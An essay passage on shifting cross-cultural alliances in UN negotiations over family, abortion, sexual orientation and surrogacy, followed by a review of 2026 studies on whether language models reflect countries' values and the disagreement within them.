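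Negotiating by consensus gives a few determined governments a lot of influence. If 170 delegations like a paragraph and ten refuse to accept it, the 170 often give way on a phrase to save the rest. Delegations can also easily trade support. Delegates from a poor country may care a great deal about aid and hardly at all about the definition of a family, so they can back another delegation's wording on families in return for help on aid. Anyone reading the result would think the two governments agreed about the family, when only one of them cared about the definition. A government that still dislikes part of the text can join the consensus and file a reservation, a statement that it does not accept certain paragraphs.

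The documents are rarely legally binding. But later negotiators usually start from phrases that governments have already accepted, which diplomats call agreed language, so a phrase that one side gets into a document can reappear thirty years later.

### Cairo and Beijing

In September 1994, delegates from about 180 countries met in Cairo for the International Conference on Population and Development. The draft programme aimed to slow population growth, partly by giving women access to contraception and other reproductive health care. The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, takes part in such conferences alongside states, and it objected to much of the draft. Two months before the conference, the Los Angeles Times' *Vatican Seeks Islamic Allies in Clash With U.N. Over Population Control* reported that the Vatican was looking for allies in the Islamic world. Vatican officials had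 already reached an agreement with representatives of three pan-Islamic organisations on 8 June, according to a three-page Arabic document described in The Independent's *World Population Conference*. Their common statement opposed the draft's "individualistic approach towards life", which they thought harmed families and society.

Less than 10% of the draft was in dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Western Envoys to Global Population Meeting Push Compromise*. One sentence urged an end to discrimination against "other unions" besides marriage. Many Islamic leaders thought it condoned homosexuality, and Egypt was reportedly seeking Iran's support to remove it. Caribbean delegates had wanted the phrase to cover the common-law marriages traditional in their countries. Conservative Catholics and Islamists also attacked the passage on reproductive health as creating a universal right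 to abortion. The European Union drafted a compromise that gave each nation the sovereign right to set reproductive policy, in line with its own laws and international human rights standards. Conservative Ireland and the liberal Scandinavian countries both supported it.

Each side got part of what it wanted. Delegates dropped the phrase "other unions", but recognised that various forms of the family exist in different societies. They agreed that nobody should promote abortion as a method of family planning, and that each country decides its own abortion law. They also agreed that abortion should be safe where it is legal, and that couples and individuals have a right to decide how many children to have and when. Women's organisations, including DAWN, a network of feminists from developing countries, had lobbied hard for that right. Some governments had put activists from such organisations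 on their delegations.

Sheridan (1994), in *A holy but frail alliance*, argued as the conference opened that the Vatican and its Muslim allies had separate aims. The Vatican wanted to moderate the text, while Islamists had little interest in it and used the conference to attack the West and secular governments in the Middle East. Muslim governments disagreed about whether to attend. Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Iraq and Lebanon stayed away, while Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, argued that they should come and oppose anything contrary to Islamic law. Iran and other Muslim countries ran birth-control programmes, and some Islamic scholars held that abortion could be permissible in the first trimester. The Vatican had therefore allied with one side of an argument among Muslims, much as we would expect if value conflicts run within cultures. Sheridan also thought the alliance was unlikely to outlive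 the conference, but it did.

Delegates reopened many of the same questions a year later at the UN's Fourth World Conference on Women in Beijing. *What Happened at Beijing*, published in First Things, is a detailed and openly partisan account of the negotiations by Mary Ann Glendon, the Harvard law professor who led the Holy See's delegation. The main coalition opposing the Holy See consisted of the European Union, whose 15 members negotiated as a bloc, and Barbados, Canada, Namibia and South Africa. According to Glendon, the coalition wanted to replace "the family" with "families" and resisted favourable references to motherhood, religion and the rights of parents. The Holy See responded by quoting the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which calls the family "the natural and fundamental group unit of society".

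Both coalitions thus claimed to defend universal rights, and neither spoke for a culture, though a few Islamic countries asked to opt out of some equality measures on cultural and religious grounds. Glendon, the Vatican's chief delegate, thought the Europeans were right to reject cultural exceptions to human rights, so on that question she agreed with her opponents against some of her allies.

By the middle of the conference, she suspected that the EU's negotiators did not represent public opinion or even government policy at home. Her delegation issued a press release on a Friday night. Members of European legislatures began asking what their delegates were doing, and by Monday the negotiations were moving again. This is only her account, but it shows how freely a delegation can act when nobody at home is monitoring it.

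Delegates left "sexual rights" out of the final text and did not recognise rights based on sexual orientation, which Canada had pressed for. They accepted that women have a right to "decide freely and responsibly on matters related to their sexuality". An American official wrote afterwards that the result met his government's goals. The Holy See accepted parts of the document but rejected the whole section on health. Of the 181 delegations, 43 formally registered serious concerns, so there was a good deal of disagreement despite the "consensus".

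### The "Baptist-burqa" network

In 2003, Brazil introduced a resolution at the UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of 53 states that the Human Rights Council has since replaced. The resolution expressed concern about human rights violations based on sexual orientation. Pakistan, Egypt and other Muslim-majority states led the resistance. The Commission voted 24 to 17, with 10 abstentions, to postpone the decision, and Brazil eventually let the resolution lapse.

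In *Culture Wars Gone Global*, the political scientist Clifford Bob (2012) describes how American Christian groups joined the campaign against the resolution. Lynn Allred, the communications director of United Families International, decided to fly to Geneva as soon as she heard of it. Her organisation had no vote, so she and other activists turned to diplomats from countries that did, such as Egypt and Pakistan. She later compared one of the Egyptian diplomats to Superman. Bob calls this partnership the "Baptist-burqa" network and traces it to Beijing and earlier disputes.

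Bob argues that the network depended on trust and respect between religions as much as on tactics. Allred's admiration for the Egyptian is weak evidence of this, because lobbyists have good reason to praise the diplomats they rely on. But the partnership lasted for years, which would be surprising if the partners had only tolerated each other.

Activists also carry arguments and warnings from country to country. In the Illiberalism Studies Program's *Ten Years After the Global Right Wing* (2022), Bob describes how a Swedish court convicted a Pentecostal preacher of hate speech for a sermon against homosexuality. American conservative lawyers travelled to Sweden to help him, and the Swedish Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The lawyers then helped bring him to California before its referendum on same-sex marriage. He spoke there in Swedish, with an English translation, as a warning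 of what legalisation might lead to.

Bob also gives the example of Brazilian gun owners, who asked America's National Rifle Association to help defeat a referendum to ban private gun sales. After they won, the association used their victory to rouse its own members. Bob argues that local activists choose which foreigners to work with and use them for their own purposes, so he rejects the common description of such campaigns as American exports.

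### Latin America and the resolutions on sexual orientation

Supporters of gay rights built an equally mixed alliance. The South African activist Beverley Ditsie had addressed the Beijing conference on lesbian rights in 1995. When Brazil's resolution failed, supporters switched to joint statements, which do not need a majority. In 2008 Argentina read one out in the General Assembly on behalf of 66 states, and Syria answered with a counter-statement from nearly 60. Three years later South Africa presented a resolution on sexual orientation and gender identity to the Human Rights Council, whose 47 members the General Assembly elects. It passed narrowly, and Latin American governments took the lead on the resolutions that followed:

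| Year | What the Council decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | To commission a study of violence and discrimination | 23 | 19 | 3 |
| 2014 | To have the study updated | 25 | 14 | 7 |
| 2016 | To appoint an independent expert | 23 | 18 | 6 |
| 2019 | To renew the expert's mandate | 27 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | To renew it again | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| 2025 | To renew it again | 29 | 15 | 3 |

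The Council's membership changes every year, so a larger majority in the table does not necessarily mean that any government changed its mind.

Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Uruguay led the 2016 resolution, and 628 non-governmental organisations from 151 countries supported it. Cuba, Vietnam, Mongolia and South Korea voted for it along with France and Germany. South Africa had sponsored the first resolution but abstained on this one, complaining that its sponsors had been confrontational.

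Pakistan proposed amendments on behalf of nearly all the members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, and the Council accepted several. One, worded almost exactly as in Cairo, required implementation to respect each country's sovereign rights and its people's religious and ethical values, while conforming to universal human rights. African states then tried to suspend the expert's work in a committee of the General Assembly, but Latin American governments defeated the attempt by 84 votes to 77, with 17 abstentions.

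Brazil was the first country to raise gay rights, and South Africa sponsored the first successful resolution on them. People who describe gay rights as a Western import have to explain both facts. They might reply that Latin America is largely Western in its languages, religion and law, but Huntington counted it as a separate civilization, and the reply would not apply to Vietnam. The UN LGBTI Core Group, an informal caucus of states that coordinates work on these rights, has included Japan and Nepal.

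Supporters of abortion rights also work across borders. In 2019 they met in Nairobi to mark 25 years since the Cairo conference. Their declaration, the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Global Declaration on Abortion* (2020), reports that more than 50 countries had liberalised their abortion laws since Cairo, and that an estimated 25 million of the world's 56 million abortions a year are unsafe. These campaigners have won more in national parliaments than at the UN, where the Cairo wording on abortion has hardly changed.

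### Russia's "traditional values" resolutions

Between 2009 and 2012, Russia persuaded the Human Rights Council to adopt three resolutions on traditional values and human rights, by 26 votes to 15, 24 to 14 and 25 to 15. In the second, the Council affirmed that dignity, freedom and responsibility are traditional values that all humanity shares. Western governments objected that men in many countries cite tradition to justify violence against women. The sponsors partly addressed this objection in the third resolution by including a clause that nobody may invoke tradition to justify practices that violate human rights law.

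The 2012 vote on traditional values only partly fits Huntington's division between the West and the rest. The United States and every EU member of the Council opposed the resolution, while China, India, Saudi Arabia and Uganda supported it, but Botswana, Mauritius, Mexico and Costa Rica voted with the West. Some votes are also hard to explain as statements of moral belief. Cuba, Ecuador and Thailand supported the traditional values resolution, although all three had voted for the resolution on sexual orientation the year before. Hungary and Poland opposed it, although Hungary's prime minister was Viktor Orbán, who later became one of Europe's best-known champions of traditional values. EU members usually coordinate their votes at the Council, and this probably mattered more than either government's views on tradition.

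The two alliances fought over Cairo's wording again in 2014, when Egypt and others proposed a resolution on protecting the family. Chile, Uruguay, France and Ireland wanted to add that various forms of the family exist, as delegates had agreed in Cairo. Russia moved that the Council not consider the addition, and the motion passed by 22 votes to 20, with 4 abstentions. The Council then adopted the resolution by 26 votes to 14.

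### The Geneva Consensus Declaration

The broadest conservative alliance of governments so far formed around the Geneva Consensus Declaration, which the United States launched in October 2020 with Brazil, Egypt, Hungary, Indonesia and Uganda. On Huntington's map, these six sponsors belong to four civilizations. The text, which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes, affirms that there is "no international right to abortion" and that states have no duty to pay for it. It also commits the signatories to supporting the family and to equal opportunity for women.

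Most of the declaration is quoted from earlier UN documents, including those of Cairo and Beijing. It quotes Cairo's paragraph on abortion twice, once for the rule against promoting abortion as family planning and once for the rule that each country decides its own abortion law. It omits that paragraph's statement that abortion should be safe where it is legal.

Counts of the Geneva Consensus Declaration's signatories vary by date and source. There were 32 at the launch and 35 by mid-December 2020, according to Live Action's *Over 30 countries sign declaration promoting health of women* (2020). C-Fam, an American Catholic group that lobbies at the UN, puts the original number at 34, possibly because the signing went on for some weeks and the two groups counted on different days. The United States withdrew in 2021 under President Biden. C-Fam's *The Significance of the Geneva Consensus Declaration*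 reported later that year that Guatemala and Russia had joined. Brazil left in January 2023. When the Trump administration announced in January 2025 that it would rejoin, Rubio (2025), in *U.S. Renewed Membership In The Geneva Consensus Declaration*, spoke of more than 35 signatories.

In August 2026 the United States took over the secretariat of the Geneva Consensus Declaration from Hungary. HHS's *United States Geneva Consensus Declaration Secretariat* put the membership at more than 40. Argentina joined the same week, and C-Fam counted 43 members, while Cullinan (2026), in *US Assumes Control Over Global Anti-Abortion Geneva Consensus Declaration*, counted 42. In September Delamater (2026), in *43 Countries Have Signed a Declaration Saying There’s No Right to Abortion*, also gave 43 and reported that the organisers were aiming for 80 by 2028. By late October Cullinan (2026), in *Not A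 Culture War*, counted 47. So between a fifth and a quarter of the UN's 193 members have signed, but a more exact figure would require checking the list of names.

Signing is easy for a government because the declaration doesn't change any country's law. Argentina has allowed abortion on request up to 14 weeks since 2020. Cullinan reports that President Javier Milei's party introduced a bill to repeal that law in February 2024 but quickly withdrew it after a public outcry. Milei could sign the declaration without winning support for repeal at home. The Americans have had mixed results elsewhere in Latin America. GPAHE is a campaign group that opposes the declaration. Its *U.S. Pushes Expansion of the Anti-Abortion and Anti-LGBTQ+ Geneva Consensus Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration has four members in the region, that Bolivia declined an invitation, and that American officials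 were courting Chile.

Argentina's change of sides has affected other negotiations too. Argentina helped lead the 2016 resolution on sexual orientation. Ten years later, Uruguay, on behalf of the Latin American and Caribbean group "except Argentina", submitted a resolution on the sexual exploitation of children, according to the United Nations' *61st regular session of the Human Rights Council* (2026).

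In September 2026 conservative diplomats and organisations agreed to set up their own caucus at the UN as a counterweight to the LGBTI Core Group. Cullinan (2026) also notes that the United States and Iran both complained about phrases in the UN's declaration on pandemics that autumn. The two governments are bitter enemies, and objecting to the same document did not make them allies. Their complaints had little effect, and the General Assembly adopted the declaration with only three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*).

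A year earlier, the United States had objected to a UN declaration on chronic diseases, saying it promoted "destructive gender ideology" and abortion rights, though the document doesn't mention abortion. According to Devex's *Fight over NCD declaration reflects tough year in global health*, the objection prevented consensus, but 175 countries then voted for the declaration. A single government can therefore force a vote by blocking consensus, but it needs allies to defeat the declaration.

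### Surrogacy

If the conservative alliance rested on a single shared outlook, the same governments should work together again on other subjects. Surrogacy, in which a woman carries a pregnancy for someone else, is a recent test. On 22 June 2026 the governments of Italy, Chile and Cameroon and the Holy See presented a declaration in Geneva calling for a worldwide moratorium on surrogacy. Gonsalves (2026), in *At U.N. event, international coalition calls for global moratorium on surrogacy*, reports that they see the moratorium as a step towards abolition. An adviser to Argentina's justice ministry also spoke in support. At an earlier event in New York, the Holy See Mission (2026) had thanked Italy, Türkiye and Paraguay as its partners.

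This group overlaps only partly with the original signatories of the Geneva Consensus Declaration, which included Cameroon and Paraguay but not Italy, Türkiye or Chile. The United States, which leads the campaign against abortion, was not one of the conveners. It and Ukraine have two of the world's largest surrogacy markets, according to Statement's *States Led by Italy, Chile Seek Temporary International Surrogacy Ban*.

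The argument also appeals to people who would never sign a declaration against abortion. Reem Alsalem, the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, supports the moratorium because she thinks surrogacy exploits poor women and turns children into objects of contracts. Some feminists have opposed surrogacy for decades for similar reasons.

The opposing side is harder to identify. C-Fam's *Italy Fights EU on Gestational Surrogacy* describes a clash minutes after the launch, when Ireland criticised Alsalem on behalf of 26 of the EU's 27 members and Italy dissented. But in the parts of the speech that C-Fam quotes, Ireland objects to defining motherhood too narrowly and does not defend surrogacy. Most European states prohibit surrogacy, so many of those 26 governments agree with Italy about the practice itself and objected to a definition they thought would exclude other mothers.

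The governments in the alliance change with the issue, but the organisations behind it change less. For example, ADF International, the global arm of the conservative legal group that had helped the Swedish preacher two decades earlier, moderated the event. It is too early to say how many states will join, since Italy had not published the declaration by 10 July.

### Why these alliances break

Stoeckl and Uzlaner, writing for the Illiberalism Studies Program, studied the World Congress of Families, an American-led organisation that brings together opponents of abortion and same-sex marriage from many countries. Its founder, Allan Carlson, told the two researchers that Muslim partners became interested after a 1999 congress in Geneva and that they planned to hold the next one in Dubai. Even American Evangelicals, whom he considered the group most hostile to Islam, had agreed. Carlson said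 that when he saw the towers fall on 11 September 2001, he "just knew in an instant that our dealings with the Muslims were over."

Events had made it impossible for American Christians to appear beside Muslims, even though nobody involved had changed their mind about the family. This is some of the best evidence for Huntington in the record, because identity overrode shared values almost overnight. But it applied to one organisation, and less than two years later American activists were in Geneva asking Egyptian and Pakistani diplomats for help.

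The congress moved to Mexico City in 2004 with Catholic partners. That partnership weakened after 2013, when Pope Francis emphasised abortion and the family less than his predecessors had. The organisers then relied increasingly on Russians, whose role in the congress had been growing since the late 2000s, and many Western activists came to see Russia as the great hope of their movement.

Stoeckl and Uzlaner found that the partners in this alliance often used the same words with different meanings. For example, both sides wanted to defend persecuted Christians, so the Billy Graham Evangelistic Association arranged to hold a summit on the subject in Moscow. In 2016 Russia passed a law restricting missionary work, which American Evangelicals considered persecution, and the association moved the summit to Washington. The Russian Orthodox Church wanted to protect Christians abroad but not to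 let Protestant missionaries compete with it at home. Hardliners within the Church also denounced Patriarch Kirill's meeting with the pope as heresy.

Stoeckl and Uzlaner expected Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to damage the partnership further and perhaps end it. They also expected new alliances to replace the ones that failed, because the disputes that produce them would continue. The second prediction has held up well. In 2026 the United States is again leading a declaration that Russia signed in 2021, though both countries can remain signatories without cooperating on anything else.

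### Reading values from votes

In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), the political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten worked out governments' positions from their votes in the General Assembly. Their statistical model places each country on a single line in each year. A country's support for a given resolution is then

support = β × θ + random error

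where θ is the country's position on the line and β is how sharply the resolution divides countries along it. Each resolution also has two cut-off points. If support is above the upper one, the country votes yes. If it is below the lower one, the country votes no, and in between it abstains.

Suppose that β is 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and −0.5, and we ignore the error. A country at 1 would then vote yes, a country at 0 would abstain, and a country at −1 would vote no. On a resolution where β is 0, a country's position would not help predict its vote. To compare years, Bailey and colleagues use resolutions that the Assembly votes on repeatedly with the same wording. If a country changes its vote on one of these, the reason is more likely to be a change in its position than in the question.

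They found that this one line explains much of UN voting, and they interpret it as a government's attitude to the international order led by the United States. Two governments may therefore vote together on a moral question because they vote together on nearly everything. Cuba's support for Russia on traditional values in 2012 is probably an example. But a government's attitude to that order depends partly on what it thinks of individual rights, so the line partly reflects values too.

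Alliances over sex and the family follow the usual geopolitical alignments less closely than most. Cuba and Vietnam rarely side with France and Germany against Russia and China, but they did on sexual orientation in 2016. The United States rarely joins Belarus, Sudan and Iraq in anything, but all four signed the Geneva Consensus Declaration in 2020. These combinations are hard to explain by geopolitics alone. The governments, or the people advising them, seem to have cared about the issues themselves.

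Even a government that cares about an issue may not share its citizens' views. Brazil proposed the first resolution on sexual orientation in 2003, co-sponsored the Geneva Consensus Declaration in 2020 and withdrew from it in 2023. The United States led the declaration, left it and came back within five years. These reversals happened because power passed between the sides of a divided society, not because the values of Brazilians and Americans changed that quickly. This supports the view that the conflict runs within countries, though no one could have seen that from a single vote or signature.

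How well a signature matches public opinion also varies widely. Indonesia and Poland were both original signatories. Nearly all Indonesians disapprove of abortion, but most Poles do not call it morally unacceptable.

Some governments may also take up these causes for reasons that have little to do with morality. López Trujillo, the Vatican cardinal who was seeking Muslim allies in 1994, claimed that several heads of state privately agreed with him but could not say so because they depended on aid from international agencies. Andrea Krizsan, a Hungarian political scientist whom Cullinan quotes, sees the recent campaigns as part of an autocratic project to rank citizens, with women and gay people near the bottom. Her explanation fits some signatories better than others, since Poland and Argentina had elected governments when they signed. It also doesn't explain why attacking gay rights wins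 a ruler support, which must depend partly on what the public already believes.

Activists are better evidence of shared values than governments are, because they choose their causes and usually have no trade deals or military bases to protect. Allred chose to go to Geneva, and Ditsie chose to speak in Beijing. But few people care enough about these questions to travel abroad for them. Malka and colleagues found that people with little interest in politics combine moral and economic opinions differently from those who follow it closely. The activists who meet at the UN may therefore have more in common with one another than the people they claim to represent do.

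## What language models do when asked to represent a country

Researchers who want to know whether an AI system reflects a country's values usually start from surveys, because diplomats' votes are a poor guide to what their fellow citizens believe. They ask a language model survey questions and compare its answers with the country's average. Then they tell the model which country the user comes from, or ask it to answer as someone from that country would. If its answers move closer to the average, they count the model as better aligned with the culture.

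A few studies from 2023 and 2024 set this pattern, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Durmus and colleagues assembled questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's polls, and Cao and colleagues tested ChatGPT on Hofstede's dimensions. Tao and colleagues placed GPT models on Inglehart and Welzel's map, where the default answers fell closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The difficulty with averages was clear from the start, since Durmus's group admitted it had no clear way to handle disagreement among a country's own citizens, as Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) point out in *Carefully Considering Culture*.

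A model can also score well for a country without representing that country in particular. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers came closest to India's, but only because they tended towards the global average and India lies near it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses a better target than the average answer. It correlates the share of a country's people in favour on each topic with the share of a model's responses in favour. But for most pairs of countries in that study, the two countries' shares correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that imitated one country perfectly would also score well for most of the others.

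### Matching the average without representing anyone

Imagine a country where 100 people rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Fifty answer 2 and fifty answer 9, so the average is 5.5. Three models answer the same question many times:

| The model's answers | Gap between its average and the country's | Chance of matching a random citizen's answer | Average distance from a random citizen |
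|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6, equally often | 0 | 0% | 3.5 |
| Always 2 | 3.5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 2 and 9, equally often | 0 | 50% | 3.5 |

The first and third models both match the average perfectly, but only the third gives answers that citizens give. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare how often each answer occurs. Measuring the model's distance from each citizen doesn't help, because any answer from 2 to 9 is 3.5 points away on average.

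Few countries split this neatly. When most people hold moderate views, the average describes many of them fairly well, so the problem is worst on the questions that divide a country most.

### Country and social position in Europe

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with individual people instead of national averages. They used the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. The questions covered trust, gay rights, climate change and obedience, among other subjects, and included Schwartz's 21 descriptions of a person. The researchers asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions in English, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. They told the models nothing about the user, so the study shows whose values the default answers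 resemble, not how well a model imitates a country.

For each question, a person's alignment with a model is

score = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of answer options)

If a respondent answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The respondent's overall score is the average over all the questions. Across the whole sample, the models' mean scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale. The middle is never very far from anyone's answer, so a model can score well by choosing it without reflecting any particular group.

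Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, about 0.09 apart. The widest gap for any single social characteristic was 0.051, between Protestants and the lowest-scoring religious groups, Muslims and Orthodox Christians. People who were comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 above those who found it hardest to manage, and women scored less than 0.01 above men. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and so on. The gaps between countries hardly changed, so Swedes do not score higher merely because more of them are rich or well educated.

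Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. Fifteen social characteristics together explained about as much as country did, or somewhat less. The two overlapped only partly, and together they explained between 27.8% and 42.8% of the variation.

Nationality matters, but people in the same country still differ widely in their values. A person's country predicts as much as 15 other facts about them, yet it leaves at least 72% of the variation unexplained, even allowing for careless answers.

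The result also depends on what counts as a value. On Schwartz's 21 items alone, country explained a much smaller share of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and the social characteristics mattered more by comparison. But for Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained far more than the social characteristics did. The general pattern fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people in different countries largely agree on general values.

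When the researchers let the effect of each characteristic vary by country, their predictions improved only moderately. Education and religion therefore seem to affect how close people are to the models in much the same way across Europe. This is some evidence that similar characteristics divide people in different European countries.

This evidence is indirect, because the score measures how far a person is from a model but not in which direction. Someone much more religious than the model and someone much less religious can have the same score, so these percentages don't estimate how much values themselves vary between countries. The analysis also left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial subjects or specific institutions.

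### Wide disagreement, narrow replies

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used everyday requests, such as help with writing or planning a trip. The team, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests, with four replies to choose from. The researchers prepared three of the replies, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply.

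Most of the requests concerned Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, traditional against secular-rational values and survival against self-expression values. In all five countries, the distribution of people's choices had a single peak around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each person saw only about seven requests per dimension, and even someone choosing at random would often have ended up some way from the middle.

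Chance cannot explain the contrast with the models, though. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models and had another model classify the replies. In English, nearly all of them fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model on each. Even that overstates the overlap, because it includes people more secular than any of the models. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

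This narrowness also matters for training. Developers commonly teach a model what people prefer by showing them several of its replies and recording which one they choose. Suppose two users write "I'm struggling with a loss," and one wants a reply that draws on her faith while the other wants a secular one. If all the replies are secular, developers learn nothing about the first user's faith from her choice.

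Taking more samples from the same model does little to fix this, because each sample leans the same way. If a model gives a religious reply 4% of the time and writes four replies independently, the chance that at least one is religious is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. In the study, an average of about 15% of sets of four replies also contained one expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help, because a reply's wording can change without its values changing.

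Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%. All four training methods they tested then learned preferences at both ends of each dimension much better. These replies from a single model worked better than replies drawn independently from 21 models. The models could evidently write the missing replies but rarely did so unprompted. The method still depends on how the model interprets "diverse", and 40% of sets had no traditional reply.

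The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so researchers can see where people disagree as well as what the majority prefers.

### Language and nationality as cues

Most of the evidence suggests that models reflect a country's opinion less well when asked in the local language, such as Arabic for Egypt. Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages. For three of the four models, using the local language moved the answers slightly further from those of people who had taken the survey in that language.

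*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss across 26 models and 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, though the models' weaker command of Arabic, Persian and Turkish may be the reason. The models also gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions asked in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English. Some of those identical answers may be right, because neighbouring countries can share a typical answer on a short scale, but that doesn't explain why the figure is higher in Arabic, and surveys show that these countries differ. Iraq and Sudan, which are far apart and have very different histories, received nearly the same answers. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, gave the same answer for all the countries on only 22.6% of questions.

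Language affects longer texts too. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. They measured where each neutral passage fell between the two sides. The prompt's language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But the shifts between languages did not follow the cultural-values map more closely than chance, so prompting a model in a country's language does not reliably make it express that country's values. Differences in how the researchers worded the request accounted for 88% of the total variation.

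Stating a nationality has a clearer effect. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Some prompts included a sentence like "I am from India." GPT-5.4's advice followed the stated nationality regardless of the language the user wrote in. When the user wrote in the local language, Claude's advice moved further towards family and authority, while Gemini's moved towards individual choice.

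The advice was still generally more individualist than the survey answers from the user's country, with the largest gap for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, and Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated picture of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan. That may be right, but Japan was also the most individualist of the ten countries on his survey measure, so a model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice would also appear to underrate Japan's individualism. The study also converts survey averages and another model's ratings of the advice to the same five-point scale, but a 4 may not mean the same thing on both.

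The result also depends on how the researcher asks. When Wedgwood and colleagues told GPT-5.4 that the user came from a given country, the gap between its answers and that country's survey responses barely changed, from 0.343 to 0.336. When they asked it to predict how a person from that country would answer, the gap fell to 0.270. Part of the remaining gap reflects disagreement among citizens rather than the model's error, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population's. If 62% of a country says yes and 38% says no, the best single answer is yes, and the gap is still 0.38.

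Zahraei and colleagues found that asking models for a prediction moved their answers closer to the country's average but narrowed the spread. Overall, the answers matched the actual distribution of opinion slightly less well.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) shows that a model can have a coarse picture of a country. Wang gave two small models descriptions of real European Social Survey respondents from 30 countries and asked them to predict each respondent's answers to 42 questions. When the descriptions included only age and sex, the models' country averages had no relation to the real ones (the median correlation was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. The name alone did just as well, and adding education, income, politics and other details brought no consistent improvement.

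The models could barely predict how people in the same country differ. Their simulated answers correlated with real ones at no more than about 0.03 within a country, whereas a simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21. In effect, the models applied one assumption to everyone of the same nationality. Averaging the real survey answers of a country's neighbours, without a language model, ranked countries about as well as the models did and came much closer to the countries' actual positions. Larger models may do better, and some of the errors came from the answer format. When the scale had numbers but no words at its ends, the models ranked countries almost exactly backwards on whether gay people should be free to live as they wish.

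### Whether models understate disagreement

Several studies from 2026 directly measured whether models understate the disagreement within a country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models' answers for a given country varied much less than those of its people and did not reach the country's position on the values map.

The most detailed test is in Ziaei (2026), *The Limits of Simulated Societies*. She gave models short profiles of World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries, including their general outlook and religion, and had the models answer for them. She then divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones and 0 means they are all the same. GPT-4o scored 0.58, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.60 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.87. Llama 3.1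 scored 1.22 before any training to follow instructions and 0.59 after the first stage of that training.

Training a model on survey answers made its predictions more accurate but more uniform. The most accurate model in the study got 57.9% of answers right, and its answers varied half as much as people's real answers. That figure was 70% to 87% in Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% in Nigeria. Always choosing each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any model, but would have shown no disagreement within countries. Researchers who select models for accuracy therefore favor those that leave out minority opinions.

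A ratio below 1 does not by itself prove stereotyping, because a best guess always varies less than the thing it predicts. If everything in the profiles accounted for a quarter of the variance in people's answers, a perfect forecaster's guesses would have half the standard deviation of the real answers. A better test is to let the model answer with some randomness. If the model accurately represented how much people with the same profile differ, the ratio would then rise to about 1. Ziaei raised the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1, and the most accurate model's ratio went from 0.50 to 0.51.

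Pothugunta and Lalor compared how much ten models agreed in their answers with how much people in ten countries agreed in theirs. The models agreed with one another more than people did in 10 of 12 subject areas in the ethnically diverse countries, and in 8 of 12 in the more homogeneous ones. Ethical norms, the area that includes abortion, was an exception in both groups. This is weaker evidence than Ziaei's because it measures agreement between different companies' models rather than how one model represents a country.

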